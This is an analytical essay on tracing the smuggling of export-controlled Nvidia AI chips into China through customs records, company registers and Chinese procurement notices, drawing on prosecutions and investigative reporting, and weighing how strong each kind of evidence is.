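The Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. That is about twelve times the value of all fifty C4ADS shipments. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) notes that the government announced looser rules for the H200 on the same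 day it announced the case. However, the chips needed a licence when Hsu's group shipped them.

Prosecutors allege that workers in warehouses around New York covered Nvidia's labels with new ones bearing the name "SANDKYAN", a company that does not exist. They accuse Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology firm, of directing the work. The export papers allegedly described the goods as generic computer parts, and The Wire China reports that some shipments left for Canada as "adapters". Gong and another defendant, Benlin Yuan, had pleaded not guilty by March 2026.

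An analyst who searched for "Nvidia", "GPU" or "H100" would have found none of those shipments. Analysts could search for "SANDKYAN" only after prosecutors published the name, and that search works only if the name was on the paperwork as well as on the boxes.

The search would have failed because of the transport routes even if the descriptions had been truthful. Hsu's first 60 boards flew from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. American air cargo records are closed to the public, and Singapore doesn't disclose its customs data. The search would probably have missed the later shipments to Canada too, because only about 5% of US exports to Canada by value go by ship.

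Where records include declared values, investigators can search for implausible shipments instead of product names. An "adapter" declared at $180,000 deserves attention whatever its brand. So does a cargo that doesn't fit its sender's business. Gong's company, for example, provided computer services to internet cafés, supermarkets and karaoke businesses. Both searches return many harmless results, and a smuggler who lies about the value as well as the description can avoid the value search.

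Keyword searches therefore produce a biased sample. They find traders who were careless, thought they were acting lawfully or saw no need to hide, but miss organised groups like the one in this case. An increase in "H100" entries from Vietnam could reflect more diversion or more accurate declarations. If a country has no such entries, it may be free of smuggling, or smugglers there may be declaring the chips as "computer parts".

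The authorities also found the goods in other ways. Commerce Department agents detained one of Hsu's shipments in Atlanta in February 2025. That May, they received a tip about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse and quietly removed the chips. The group, apparently believing the chips had been stolen, offered an undercover agent a $1 million ransom. Before paying, it sent a team to inspect the goods. Federal investigators watched on surveillance cameras as the team opened the "SANDKYAN" boxes and compared the contents with photographs of the original Nvidia labels.

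## Finding out who owns the buyer

Shipment records can name a buyer without showing its beneficial owner, the person or organisation that ultimately owns or controls it. The investigators who traced two consignments to Chengdu, for example, found little more than the receiver's name. Company registers can sometimes identify the beneficial owner. However, finding a Chinese owner doesn't prove diversion, and companies without one can also divert chips.

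### What company registers publish

| Place | What the public can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Directors, shareholders, paid-in capital, address, stated business; accounts for many companies | The official list of controllers; the people behind nominees |
| Malaysia | Directors, shareholders, capital, address; accounts for many companies | The beneficial ownership register |
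| Hong Kong | Directors, shareholders, share capital, address | Private companies' accounts; their lists of controllers |
| United States | Depends on the state; California and Florida name officers or managers, while Delaware publishes very little | Usually the shareholders, and private companies' accounts |
| China | Shareholders, registered capital, past changes and the legal representative, who can sign for the company | Beneficial ownership filings |

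Most of these records are free or cost a few dollars, although China has made its records harder to access from abroad. Singapore, Malaysia, Hong Kong and China all require companies to identify their beneficial owners, but only officials and certain other authorised users can see this information. The United States planned a similar register for officials, but in March 2025 it exempted companies formed in the country.

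The public usually sees the legal shareholder, who may be a nominee holding the shares for someone else. The chain of ownership can also lead to a company in a place such as the British Virgin Islands, where shareholder lists are not public.

Searching from the parent company down can be easier. Companies listed on a stock exchange publish annual reports that name their large shareholders and main subsidiaries, so a Chinese group's report may mention a foreign subsidiary whose own register entry doesn't identify its parent.

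### From a name to an owner

Suppose a Malaysian company bought 100 H100 servers for $30 million in June 2024. An investigator first needs its registration number, because companies change their names and unrelated firms can have similar ones. The investigator then collects the old filings as well as the current profile, and lists every director, shareholder and address with dates. The dates matter because if a Chinese group took over the company in 2025, the purchase a year earlier may have been lawful.

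The investigator then repeats the search for each shareholder that is itself a company. Say a Hong Kong company owns 70% of the Malaysian buyer, and a Chinese group owns 60% of the Hong Kong company. The Chinese group normally controls the buyer because it can outvote the other shareholders at both levels, even though its economic interest in the buyer is only 42% (60% of 70%).

A shared director can connect companies that have no shareholder in common. Some Chinese names are common, and different ones can be spelled the same in the Latin alphabet, so a matching name also needs a second matching detail, such as an address or the name in Chinese characters.

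The company's finances may show whether it could have afforded the servers. If its owners paid in only $100,000, the other $29.9 million came from somewhere else, perhaps a loan or a customer's advance payment. Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong publish many of the claims that lenders hold over a company's assets, and American lenders file similar notices with state governments. A bank's claim on the servers would suggest an ordinary financed purchase. If there is no sign of a loan, the investigator should try to find out who else supplied the money.

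Staff numbers need similarly careful interpretation. A reseller can operate with three employees, but a company that runs 100 servers needs technicians or a contract with a data-centre operator.

The last step is to check the premises. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the 100 servers would need about 1.6 megawatts, far more than an accountant's office can supply. If the company's registered address is such an office, the servers are presumably elsewhere, and the investigator can ask the company which data centre holds them. A refusal is not very informative, because data centres often keep their customers' names confidential.

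### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

The Commerce Department gives exporters a list of "red flags", signs that a customer may be planning an unlawful export. Some resemble the signs investigators look for in company registers.

| Sign in public records | Common innocent explanation | Closest red flag for exporters |
|---|---|---|
| The company is new | Developers often create a company for each data centre | The customer has little or no business background |
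| It shares an address with many others | They use the same accountant or company-formation agent | The address resembles that of a restricted party |
| It has a nominee director | Singapore and Malaysia require a locally resident director | No direct equivalent |
| Its stated business is not computing | The description is out of date, or the company is changing business | The product does not suit the customer's line of business |

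The department's example of the last flag is a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers. A property company could plausibly have AI servers, since some of the largest data-centre owners are real-estate investment trusts, but these trusts mostly rent out space and power to tenants who supply their own chips.

One sign is not enough to identify a front company. Suppose 1,000 companies in a country buy AI servers and 20 of them are fronts. If a sign applies to 80% of the fronts and 20% of the honest companies, it picks out 16 fronts and 196 honest companies. Requiring three independent signs, each as accurate as the first, would leave about 10 fronts and 8 honest companies, which is few enough to investigate. In practice, the signs are rarely independent. A formation agent can supply a new company with an address and a local director on the same day, so what look like three separate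 signs may be only one.

Tom's Hardware describes a *New York Times* finding that Chinese companies under sanctions set up new ones to keep buying advanced hardware. A new company is therefore more suspicious if it appears a month after the United States puts a similar business on the Entity List and has the same directors as that business.

Exporters can also notice warning signs that no register records. Other red flags on the department's list include a customer who offers cash for an expensive item, declines routine installation or is vague about delivery. An exporter who sees a red flag is supposed to resolve it before shipping, and deliberately ignoring it can count as knowledge of a violation. Outside investigators can't demand answers, and they usually start looking after the sale.

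These checks seem to have stopped one large order. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a US case against three men accused of using false buyers in Thailand. In October 2023, one of them allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, including 600 with chips that needed a licence for export to China. The purchase failed because of a seller's compliance controls, and an order for another 500 servers also fell through.

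The messages in that case show the risk of relying on material a company produces about itself. One of the men remarked that another company had a convincing website, pitch decks and financial records, and a second allegedly replied that he had faked them weeks earlier. Registers have a similar weakness because they mostly publish what companies file, but a filing is much harder to backdate than a website.

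### Two Nvidia partners with Chinese owners

On 25 November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia had at least two Chinese-owned customers in California: RiCloud AI, a data-centre business in San Jose, and Aivres, a server maker. C4ADS, the non-profit behind the Vietnamese shipment research, did the analysis at CBS's request. Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, says the analysis drew on dozens of corporate filings, court records and a review of Nvidia's business relationships since 2023.

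RiCloud's parent is Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, a Shenzhen-based company listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. This is an easier case than a private front company because the chain of ownership is short and the parent has to publish accounts. Nvidia made RiCloud a partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after RiCloud was incorporated.

Faisal reports that Yuxing's chief executive has a degree in national defence mobilisation from a Chinese military college. *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) adds that the company's chair used to work for a Chinese technology firm that had drawn security scrutiny in Australia. Both facts are reasons to look more closely at Yuxing, but neither shows that the military controls the company.

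RiCloud's choice of customer is more unusual. In 2026, it agreed to lease 300 servers with B300 chips for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky. Deutscher puts the company's profit for the previous year at $609,000, so the lease would cost nearly 200 times that. The price comes to $400,000 a server, or $50,000 a chip if each server holds eight, which is about what the chips might cost to buy.

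The whisky company could be a front, but it could also be a small business hoping to profit from the AI boom by renting out the servers. Knowing who its customers are and where the servers are located would help show which it is. If RiCloud still owned the servers and sent them abroad, the export would probably need a licence because RiCloud has a Chinese parent, even if the whisky company's plans were genuine.

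Faisal also says that Nvidia classifies its sales to RiCloud as domestic in its filings. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Nvidia's accounts don't name such customers. Nvidia now assigns revenue by customer headquarters, so it would be surprising if it treated RiCloud as American. If it did, the American line in its revenue table would include some Chinese-owned buyers.

Aivres is more directly connected to a restricted organisation. It used to share the name Inspur with its Chinese parent, which the United States added to the Entity List in March 2023. The California business then changed its name but kept its offices and workforce, according to Eastern Mirror's account of a *New York Times* investigation. In such a case, an old register entry can be more useful than a current one because it shows the earlier name.

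Accounts differ on how much of Aivres belongs to Inspur. Deutscher and Asia Times call it a subsidiary, while Tom's Hardware mentions a claim that Inspur owns part of it. California's register is unlikely to settle the matter, because it does not normally list shareholders.

Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. At roughly $69,000 per chip, the price for Aolani Cloud's Malaysian cluster, $3 billion would buy about 43,000 chips. Kommersant's *CBS* (2026) names Aolani and Megaspeed as recipients and says they provide AI cloud services to Chinese companies.

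Eastern Mirror describes the servers as "diverted" from South-East Asia. Asia Times says they ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba. That would also be true if the servers stayed in Malaysia and the customers logged in remotely. The export figures don't show which happened.

The *Wall Street Journal* had already traced a smaller sale by Aivres, which supplied about 2,300 Blackwell chips to a company in Jakarta. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, then gained access to them. According to PC Gamer, lawyers told the newspaper that the arrangement complied with the rules at the time, and Aivres did not respond to the newspaper's questions. A similar sale to Indonesia today would generally need a licence under the November 2026 rule, and 2,300 Blackwell chips would far exceed the rule's threshold for remote access.

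AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) notes that the US government has not accused RiCloud or Aivres of wrongdoing. Faisal says the CBS report doesn't accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing either. In May 2026, Nvidia told Gerut that its partners had to commit to strict compliance and that its own checks had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers.

C4ADS also looked at Topmost, a company reportedly linked to a Californian businessman whom prosecutors had recently charged with smuggling GPUs. Topmost describes itself on its website as an authorised reseller for the server maker 2CRSi. In October 2026, 2CRSi disclosed a grand jury subpoena concerning a client it said it had reported to the authorities. Deutscher doesn't say whether that client was Topmost, so the subpoena should not count as further evidence against Topmost.

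### Which findings amount to a violation

US export law treats Chinese ownership, control by a restricted organisation and diversion differently, but they are easy to confuse because the same investigation may look for all three.

| Situation | Violation of US export controls? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-owned company buys H100s in California and keeps them there | Generally no, because nobody has exported them |
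| The same company sends them to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence | Yes, because its parent is Chinese |
| An American-owned company sends H100s to China without a licence | Yes |
| An exporter supplies controlled technology to an Entity List organisation, or to a front buying for it, without the required licence | Yes |
| An exporter supplies an unlisted subsidiary of a listed organisation with goods that otherwise need no licence | Generally no, while the affiliates rule is suspended |
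| An exporter supplies chips for a data centre that it knows will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Yes since 19 November 2026, unless it has a licence or an exception applies |

The government can fine an exporter who didn't know about a violation, but for a criminal conviction it has to prove that the exporter acted wilfully. An investigator may therefore have good evidence that chips reached China but not that a particular seller committed a crime.

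The suspended rule would extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) calls it the "50% Affiliates Rule". The government published it on 30 September 2025 and suspended it on 10 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. An export to such a company in October 2025 could therefore have needed a licence that the same export in December did not.

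If the rule returns, the size of Inspur's stake in Aivres will have legal consequences. But a delivery to Aivres in California would not normally be an export, so the rule would matter more for listed organisations' subsidiaries abroad.

Business ties are weaker evidence than ownership. CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (4 December 2026) described a South-East Asian partner of Nvidia that is partly owned by the Chinese government and works with four blacklisted Chinese entities. A company can work with a blacklisted entity without supplying it with controlled technology, so an investigator would still have to show what the company supplied.

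The November 2026 rule requires exporters to do more of this research themselves. They must check whether anyone in China or another country under a US arms embargo directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Buyers in Malaysia and Singapore can be exempt from the new country-based licence requirement if they have an American parent company, which gives them a reason to find one. An investigator who finds an American parent should therefore check who owns it.

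### A property company that bought AI chips

Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, is nearly the reverse of Aivres. Prosecutors allege actual diversion, but the company's reported owners both lived in the United States. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) says Hon Ning Ho, a US citizen, and Cham Li, a Chinese national living in California, owned and controlled it. Despite its name, the company never took part in a property transaction.

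According to the indictment, Ho, Li and two other defendants worked together from September 2023 to November 2025. They allegedly sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped a further export of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s, and another of 50 H200s. None of the defendants sought a licence. In May 2026, Gerut still described the claims as allegations.

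Prosecutors say the group received over $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. If all of it paid for the A100s, the price was about $9,700 a chip. Ten servers at $300,000 each would cost another $3 million, so the later orders must have had other funding or gone largely unpaid. Bank records like these are among the best evidence of who is behind a buyer, but outsiders almost never see them.

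An investigator who already had Janford's name could have checked Florida's free online register for its managers, address and filing dates. The name alone would have raised questions about a GPU purchase. But the investigator couldn't have compared the company's capital with its purchases, because Florida doesn't require this type of company to publish its capital or accounts. Tracing its ownership would have led to Ho and Li, as there was no Chinese parent company to find.

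Getting the name would have been harder. One of the defendants, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied the chips through an electronics company in Alabama, and a sale from Alabama to Florida leaves no customs record. The exports would have been recorded, but the United States does not make air cargo records public, and prosecutors say the group falsified paperwork and lied about where the chips were going.

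The supplier was therefore in the best position to notice that a property company was ordering AI chips, a mismatch like that of the bakery in the Commerce Department's example. Prosecutors allege that Raymond was part of the conspiracy. Fortune (2025) reports that the group also placed orders through a second US company, which the indictment does not name. Even Janford's complete records might therefore have missed some purchases.

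## Chinese procurement notices that name controlled chips

Janford's name became public only after prosecutors charged the people behind it. Buyers inside China can be much easier to find, because universities, research institutes, local governments and military units publish many of their purchases. Their procurement notices invite bids or announce contracts, and some name the H100 or another controlled chip. The notices rarely show how the chips entered the country, so they are better evidence that someone in China bought controlled chips than of who diverted them.

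### From a request to a delivery

A large public purchase in China normally goes through several stages. Suppose a university wants a server with eight H100s. It publishes a notice of intent and then a tender, which gives the technical requirements and usually a budget. Suppliers submit bids, a panel chooses one, and the university announces the winner and the price. The two sides sign a contract, and when the server arrives, the university inspects it and signs an acceptance report. Small purchases can skip some of these steps.

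| Document | What it is good evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of intent or tender | The buyer wanted the chip | Whether anyone could supply it |
| Bid | A supplier offered the chip | Whether the supplier had it |
| Award notice | The buyer accepted an offer, usually at a stated price | Whether the chip arrived |
| Contract | The supplier promised certain goods by a certain date | Whether the chip arrived |
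| Acceptance report | The buyer received the goods and checked them | How the chip entered China |

Outsiders seldom see bids or acceptance reports, so most investigations rely on awards. Baptista, Potkin and Cherney (2024) report in the Reuters investigation *Exclusive-China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers* that public buyers must check that a supplier can fulfil the order before announcing it as the winner. An award is therefore much stronger evidence than a request, although a reseller might pass the check with only a promise from its own supplier. The Wire China, which studied contracts won by Nvidia's Chinese partners, warns that awards don't show whether the products arrived.

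Writers often confuse these stages. *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss 2025) says that Chinese military bodies "have procured" Nvidia chips, but both of its military examples are notices of intent. In July 2024 and January 2025, the logistics department of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, announced plans to buy servers with H100s. In the second notice, it asked for "genuine licensed products", presumably meaning authentic ones, since the United States was not licensing H100s for the Chinese military. The paper's civilian examples are better evidence. In April 2024, for instance, a research institute in Guangdong awarded a Shenzhen company a contract for ten H100s.

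A tender can also fail, often because fewer than three qualified suppliers take part, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that suppliers couldn't get the chips. If the university in the example announces its plan in May, fails to attract enough bidders in June, tries again in July and makes an award in August, a keyword search may return four notices for one server. An analyst has to group the notices by project number, buyer and specification before counting purchases.

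### Searching the notices

As with shipment records, the search starts with the names of chips and server models. A notice may mention only "computing equipment" on its main page and give the model in an attached specification or contract, so the attachments need searching too.

C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports that buyers often bundle the chips with many other products. According to The Wire China, a Chinese signals-intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a 2.56 million yuan ($354,000) contract in late 2022 for building work that included four Nvidia workstations. A search limited to computer purchases would have missed this contract. An analyst would still need to find out which cards the workstations contained, because Nvidia also makes workstation cards that need no licence.

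Some notices give specifications without naming a model. In late 2025, several Chinese universities asked for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory. Live in the Future, describing research by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, says that only Nvidia's H200 had this much memory and that no Chinese chip did. The inference that the universities wanted H200s is reasonable but incomplete, because Nvidia also made a 141-gigabyte version of the H20. The required processing power would help distinguish the two, since the H200 has more than six times as much as the H20.

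The word "domestic" may have been a disguise, or an official may have added it to satisfy a buy-Chinese policy. Officials also copy specifications from brochures and earlier tenders. If a tender asks for "at least" 64 gigabytes of memory, a Huawei chip might qualify even though the other numbers came from an Nvidia data sheet. A named model with a matching specification is more convincing, because a clerk is unlikely to produce that match by accident. Burgiss describes a July 2024 award by Tsinghua University in Beijing for "H800 NVL" cards with 94 gigabytes of memory and a data rate of 3.9 terabytes a second.

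The analyst can then look up the supplier in company registers. If the same small company has won similar contracts from five universities, it may lead the analyst to an importer.

Two common checks on a supplier, whether Nvidia recognises it as a distributor and whether it supplies the military, are less useful than they look. C4ADS notes that one supplier of A100s was not an authorised distributor in June 2026, but an authorised distributor would have had no lawful new A100s to sell either. The Wire China found that at least 23 of Nvidia's listed partners in China have won contracts since 2022 from organisations on the Entity List, subsidiaries of defence companies or buyers whose names are concealed in the records. Many of those contracts may have had nothing to do with Nvidia, and one partner said that none of its military contracts included Nvidia products.

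The last step is to compare the award date with the date the chip first needed a licence. Secondary sources can be misleading about the licence date. Burgiss's timeline, for example, mentions the H200 only under a December 2024 rule on memory chips, although the chip needed a licence from its launch.

### Studies of completed purchases

Baptista and colleagues reviewed hundreds of tenders and counted only those with an announced winner. Between 20 November 2023 and 28 February 2024, 10 Chinese organisations obtained restricted Nvidia chips from 11 little-known retailers. The chips were in servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte. The buyers included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state-run aviation research centre and the earthquake administration of Hubei province. Each purchase involved at most several servers and several dozen chips, and the tenders ranged from about $10,000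 to $259,000.

The next large review, by C4ADS, covered a longer period and searched more than 100,000 procurement documents for a *New York Times* investigation published in August 2024. It identified 12 state-affiliated organisations, some of them on the Entity List, that had bought restricted chips since October 2022. The newspaper's reporters also contacted sellers, as a later section describes.

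In March 2026, Reuters reported that four Chinese universities had bought Super Micro systems with restricted chips over the previous year (Baptista, 2026). Two of them, Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University, belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the military and the arms industry. All seven are on the Entity List. Harbin bought a system with eight A100s, and Beihang bought one with four. Reuters did not count two other universities that had sought similar systems, because the outcome was unclear.

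In November, *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) examined 26 procurement and corporate records from that year. The records included enough prices to compare purchases. The table converts the prices at about 7.1 yuan to the dollar, the rate Reuters used.

| Buyer | Purchase | Price in yuan | Dollars per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
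| Northwestern Polytechnical University | Two H200s | 874,700 | 61,500 |
| Shenzhen University | Three H100s | 769,800 | 36,100 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | One server with an H100 | 355,000 | 49,900, including the server |
| Beihang University | Four A800s | 489,000 | 17,200 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | Four A100s | 344,000 | 12,100 |
| A public institution in Shenzhen | Six A100s | 484,800 | 11,400 |

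The prices are consistent with a working market. The two A100 prices are within about 6% of each other, although the buyers were in different cities, and newer chips cost more than older ones. The H100s cost about 60% more than the $22,500 per chip implied by the Lenovo sale in the Operation Gatekeeper case, which leaves room for both a smuggler and a reseller to profit. The prices don't prove that the chips arrived, but a price as low as $3,000 for an "H100" would have suggested a mistake.

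CNN then counted at least six blacklisted universities that had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, two of them in the previous few months, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026), carried by Scripps News, reported the purchases on the same day, 19 November. The six probably include some universities that Reuters had already named, so adding up the buyers in all these investigations would count several of them twice.

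### What the Chinese military asked for

Studies of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, have more records but less evidence of completed purchases. The largest is Costello's *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026), written for the company-data firm WireScreen. It covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and describes a network of 374 companies, from state-owned enterprises to shell companies.

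PLA units and academies requested specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of these requests were for the A100 or A800. The total counts requests rather than chips, and may include a purchase more than once if the buyer advertised it again. It also includes some requests from before the 2022 controls, when separate rules on military buyers might still have applied.

Costello told reporters that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that US technology was equipping the Chinese military. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) explains that the records document suppliers agreeing to deliver chips, but not the final delivery. Some of those suppliers very likely did deliver, but "irrefutably" is too strong without acceptance reports or some other sign that the chips were in use.

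Failed tenders can be evidence that export controls are constraining buyers. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research institute, apparently had more trouble getting chips after the controls of 2022 and 2023. Some of its tenders for American technology failed, and it advertised them again in another form. Costello concluded that the controls had slowed military buyers, who took about a year to adapt. Cheung, in *Procurement Documents Reveal AI Chip Workarounds*, also infers from procurement records that the controls constrained buyers, at least until January 2026. Because buyers may advertise failed tenders again, a rise in the number of tenders could mean that they were struggling to get chips, not that more chips were arriving.

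Tenders sometimes reveal the intended use, which customs records never do. In January 2024, a military cybersecurity unit in Beijing asked for four A100 servers that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describe a military laboratory that requested 16 H100s in May 2025 for electromagnetic and infrared modelling. They reviewed thousands of AI-related notices and are more cautious than Costello. They say the documents can't establish how much American hardware the PLA uses, and many of the notices require domestic technology.

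In December 2025, Reuters reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers that mentioned the H200. NDTV's *Explained* (2025) reports that dozens of universities and research institutes had bought or sought the chip. The evidence varies widely between institutions. One professor advertised that his laboratory already owned eight H200s, while the air force's medical university had only issued a tender for eight.

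Mixing requests with actual purchases is especially misleading when an analyst adds up chips. A county-owned company in Jiangsu, on the east coast, asked for 384 H200s in 48 servers, while a project in Xinjiang planned for more than 8,000. Almost all the chips in a total based on requests would come from the Xinjiang project, whether or not anyone built it.

Bloomberg reported that at least seven universities that support China's armed forces were seeking H200s by June 2026. The United States had begun to license some H200 exports by then, so a civilian university's request would no longer have implied that it expected to buy smuggled chips. But the seven included Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, which remained under Entity List restrictions despite the new policy.

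### C4ADS's 56 chips

C4ADS gives the most precise total for Chinese public buyers. It found that universities and research institutions had obtained at least 56 restricted chips, worth 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), in contracts dated between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026. It first published the figure in July 2026 and repeated it in September in C4ADS (2026), alongside the fifty shipments described in an earlier section, so the two reports count as one finding.

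The $1.7 million total for 56 chips works out to about $30,000, or 213,000 yuan, per chip. That is too high for an A100 or A800 and a little low for an H100, at the prices Reuters found in 2026. A mix of only A100s and H100s would have to be about three-quarters H100s to produce this average. Alternatively, the total may include some of the equipment around the chips. Wuhan University of Technology paid nearly 100,000 yuan more for a server with one H100 than Shenzhen University paid for each bare chip.

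C4ADS published four examples, and only one of them is a completed award that names a controlled GPU.

| Institution | What the document lists | Status | Controlled GPU named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Four A100s | Awarded | Yes |
| Shanghai Maritime University | Two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards | Tender, not yet awarded | Yes |
| Peking University Health Science Centre | An Nvidia network switch, Dell storage and a Huawei server | Awarded | No |
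| Minzu University of China | A facial-recognition server | Awarded | No |

The Peking University order may still be relevant to export controls because, as C4ADS notes, the United States also controls networking hardware of this kind, which links chips together. But a switch is not an AI chip, and the Huawei server could hold several makes of chip or none. The example of Minzu University, which mainly serves ethnic minorities, raises a concern about surveillance but offers no evidence about Nvidia.

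Together the examples name only six data-centre chips, so at least 50 of the 56 must come from other contracts, which may be better evidence than the examples. If the total includes the Shanghai tender, the number of chips in awarded contracts is at most 54. C4ADS offers the underlying documents on request, so another researcher could check them.

C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, as it did for shipments, so it would have missed the notices that specified 141 gigabytes of memory without naming the H200.

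### Were the chips already in China?

Nvidia's main reply to the 2024 findings was that the tenders specified products "exported and widely available before the restrictions". Its spokesperson added that the tenders did not indicate any violation by Nvidia's partners. Reuters could not rule out Nvidia's explanation, because it did not know whether the 11 sellers had used stock from before the restrictions.

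The explanation that resellers were selling existing stock is quite convincing for some chips. The wider US controls took general effect on 17 November 2023, and the purchases in the first Reuters study began three days later. A reseller could easily have had A800s in stock by then. The Tsinghua award for H800s in July 2024 required delivery within ten working days, which suggests that the supplier already had the cards in or near China.

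Even in 2026, A100s named in a notice could be second-hand chips from before the controls or chips smuggled in later, like those in the Janford case. Price doesn't distinguish the two, since a smuggled A100 and a used one would compete for the same customers.

The H100s, and any H200s bought before 2026, can't have come from old stock, because neither chip had a practical lawful route into China. When the institute in Hefei, in eastern China, asked for a server with eight H200s in June 2025, any supplier in China would have needed diverted chips to fill the order. WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) found H100s in contracts that Tsinghua University awarded between November 2025 and May 2026. It also found the RTX 5090, a gaming card that Nvidia released long after the first controls.

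The two H200s that Northwestern Polytechnical bought in October 2026 may have entered China with a licence. A US official told Congress in July that a small number of H200 sales had gone through, and Nvidia's licensed sales grew considerably over the next three months. A licensed customer or a distributor could have resold the two chips. Reuters found little information about their origin and could not find contact details for the supplier, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology.

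Even if a chip was imported lawfully, its final sale could still break US rules. According to The Wire China, companies in China can sell Nvidia products to Entity List universities only if the products were made outside the United States, fall below certain technical limits and don't contain too many controlled parts. An H200 is well above those limits. The same objection applies to old A100s that a reseller sells to Beihang. Nvidia's reply is therefore more convincing for sales to Shenzhen University than for sales to a blacklisted buyer.

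The server makers' replies are also incomplete. Dell said it had found no evidence that it shipped products with the restricted chips to the buyers Reuters named, but those buyers could still have received them through a reseller that bought the servers elsewhere or added the chips later. Super Micro said the tenders involved older or general-purpose servers that had been available in China before the controls, and that the suppliers were not known customers. The manufacturers could check using serial numbers from acceptance reports, but the notices seldom include those numbers.

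### Rented computing

A notice that names an H100 may be an order for computing time. The chips might then be in China or abroad, and several customers might share them.

Reuters found tenders in 2024 in which Chinese organisations sought access to high-end chips through American cloud providers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chinese organizations use public cloud to access restricted AI chips* (2024). Such remote access was generally lawful at the time. Counting these tenders as purchases would include chips that might never have left the United States.

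In 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical signed five contracts with Chinese companies for computing. In January, its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, each for about 441,000 yuan, for access to servers with eight H200s. If each contract covered one server running continuously, the price was about 10.8 yuan ($1.50) per chip per hour. Another Chinese institution paid 10 yuan an hour for H800s, so this estimate is plausible. Each contract cost about an eighth of what buying eight H200s would have cost at the price the university paid in October.

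The January contracts are more interesting than the later purchase because Nvidia did not receive a licence for the H200 until February. If the servers were in China in January, someone had diverted the chips. If they were in Malaysia, the chips could have been there lawfully, although a blacklisted customer would raise separate legal questions. The records contained little information about where the servers were.

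Rental contracts are also hard to convert into a number of chips. Burgiss describes a 24-month contract for Huazhong University of Science and Technology that included 43 "unit months" of H800s. That averages fewer than two units at a time, and it is unclear whether a unit is a chip or a server. If ten universities take turns renting one eight-chip server, their ten awards may all describe the same chips.

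### Small public purchases and large private ones

Public notices are a poor guide to the total trade because the buyers who need the most chips don't have to publish any. A private AI company can order servers without a tender. Loan documents or regulatory filings may reveal its purchases, but often they don't. Even for state organisations, the public databases that Reuters searched in 2024 covered only a fraction of purchases. China has since made some of these records harder to access, as a later section explains.

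The 56 chips C4ADS counted are a small fraction of those reported elsewhere. *China AI Firm Discloses $92 Million of Banned Nvidia Chip Servers* (Lin and Hawkins, April 2026) describes a single company whose servers were worth about 54 times as much as all the chips in the C4ADS count. Epoch AI's list of known smuggling cases totals about 157,000 chips, roughly 2,800 times the C4ADS count. That list covers several years and includes disputed cases, while C4ADS looked at six and a half months, but no reasonable adjustment for these differences would bring the two figures close together.

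Public buyers may also buy different chips than private buyers do. Many of the universities' purchases were A100s and A800s, which are useful for a research group but outdated for a company training a large model. An estimate of the mix of smuggled chips based on university awards would include hardly any Blackwells, even though these make up a large share of the chips in Epoch AI's two biggest cases.

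An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed the idea that the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" and told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically need 100,000 chips or more. That number is a fair objection to the claim that these notices account for China's most advanced models, but it is less relevant to password cracking or airflow simulation, for which a few servers can be enough. Analysts and executives told Reuters in 2024 that even several dozen chips could support advanced research.

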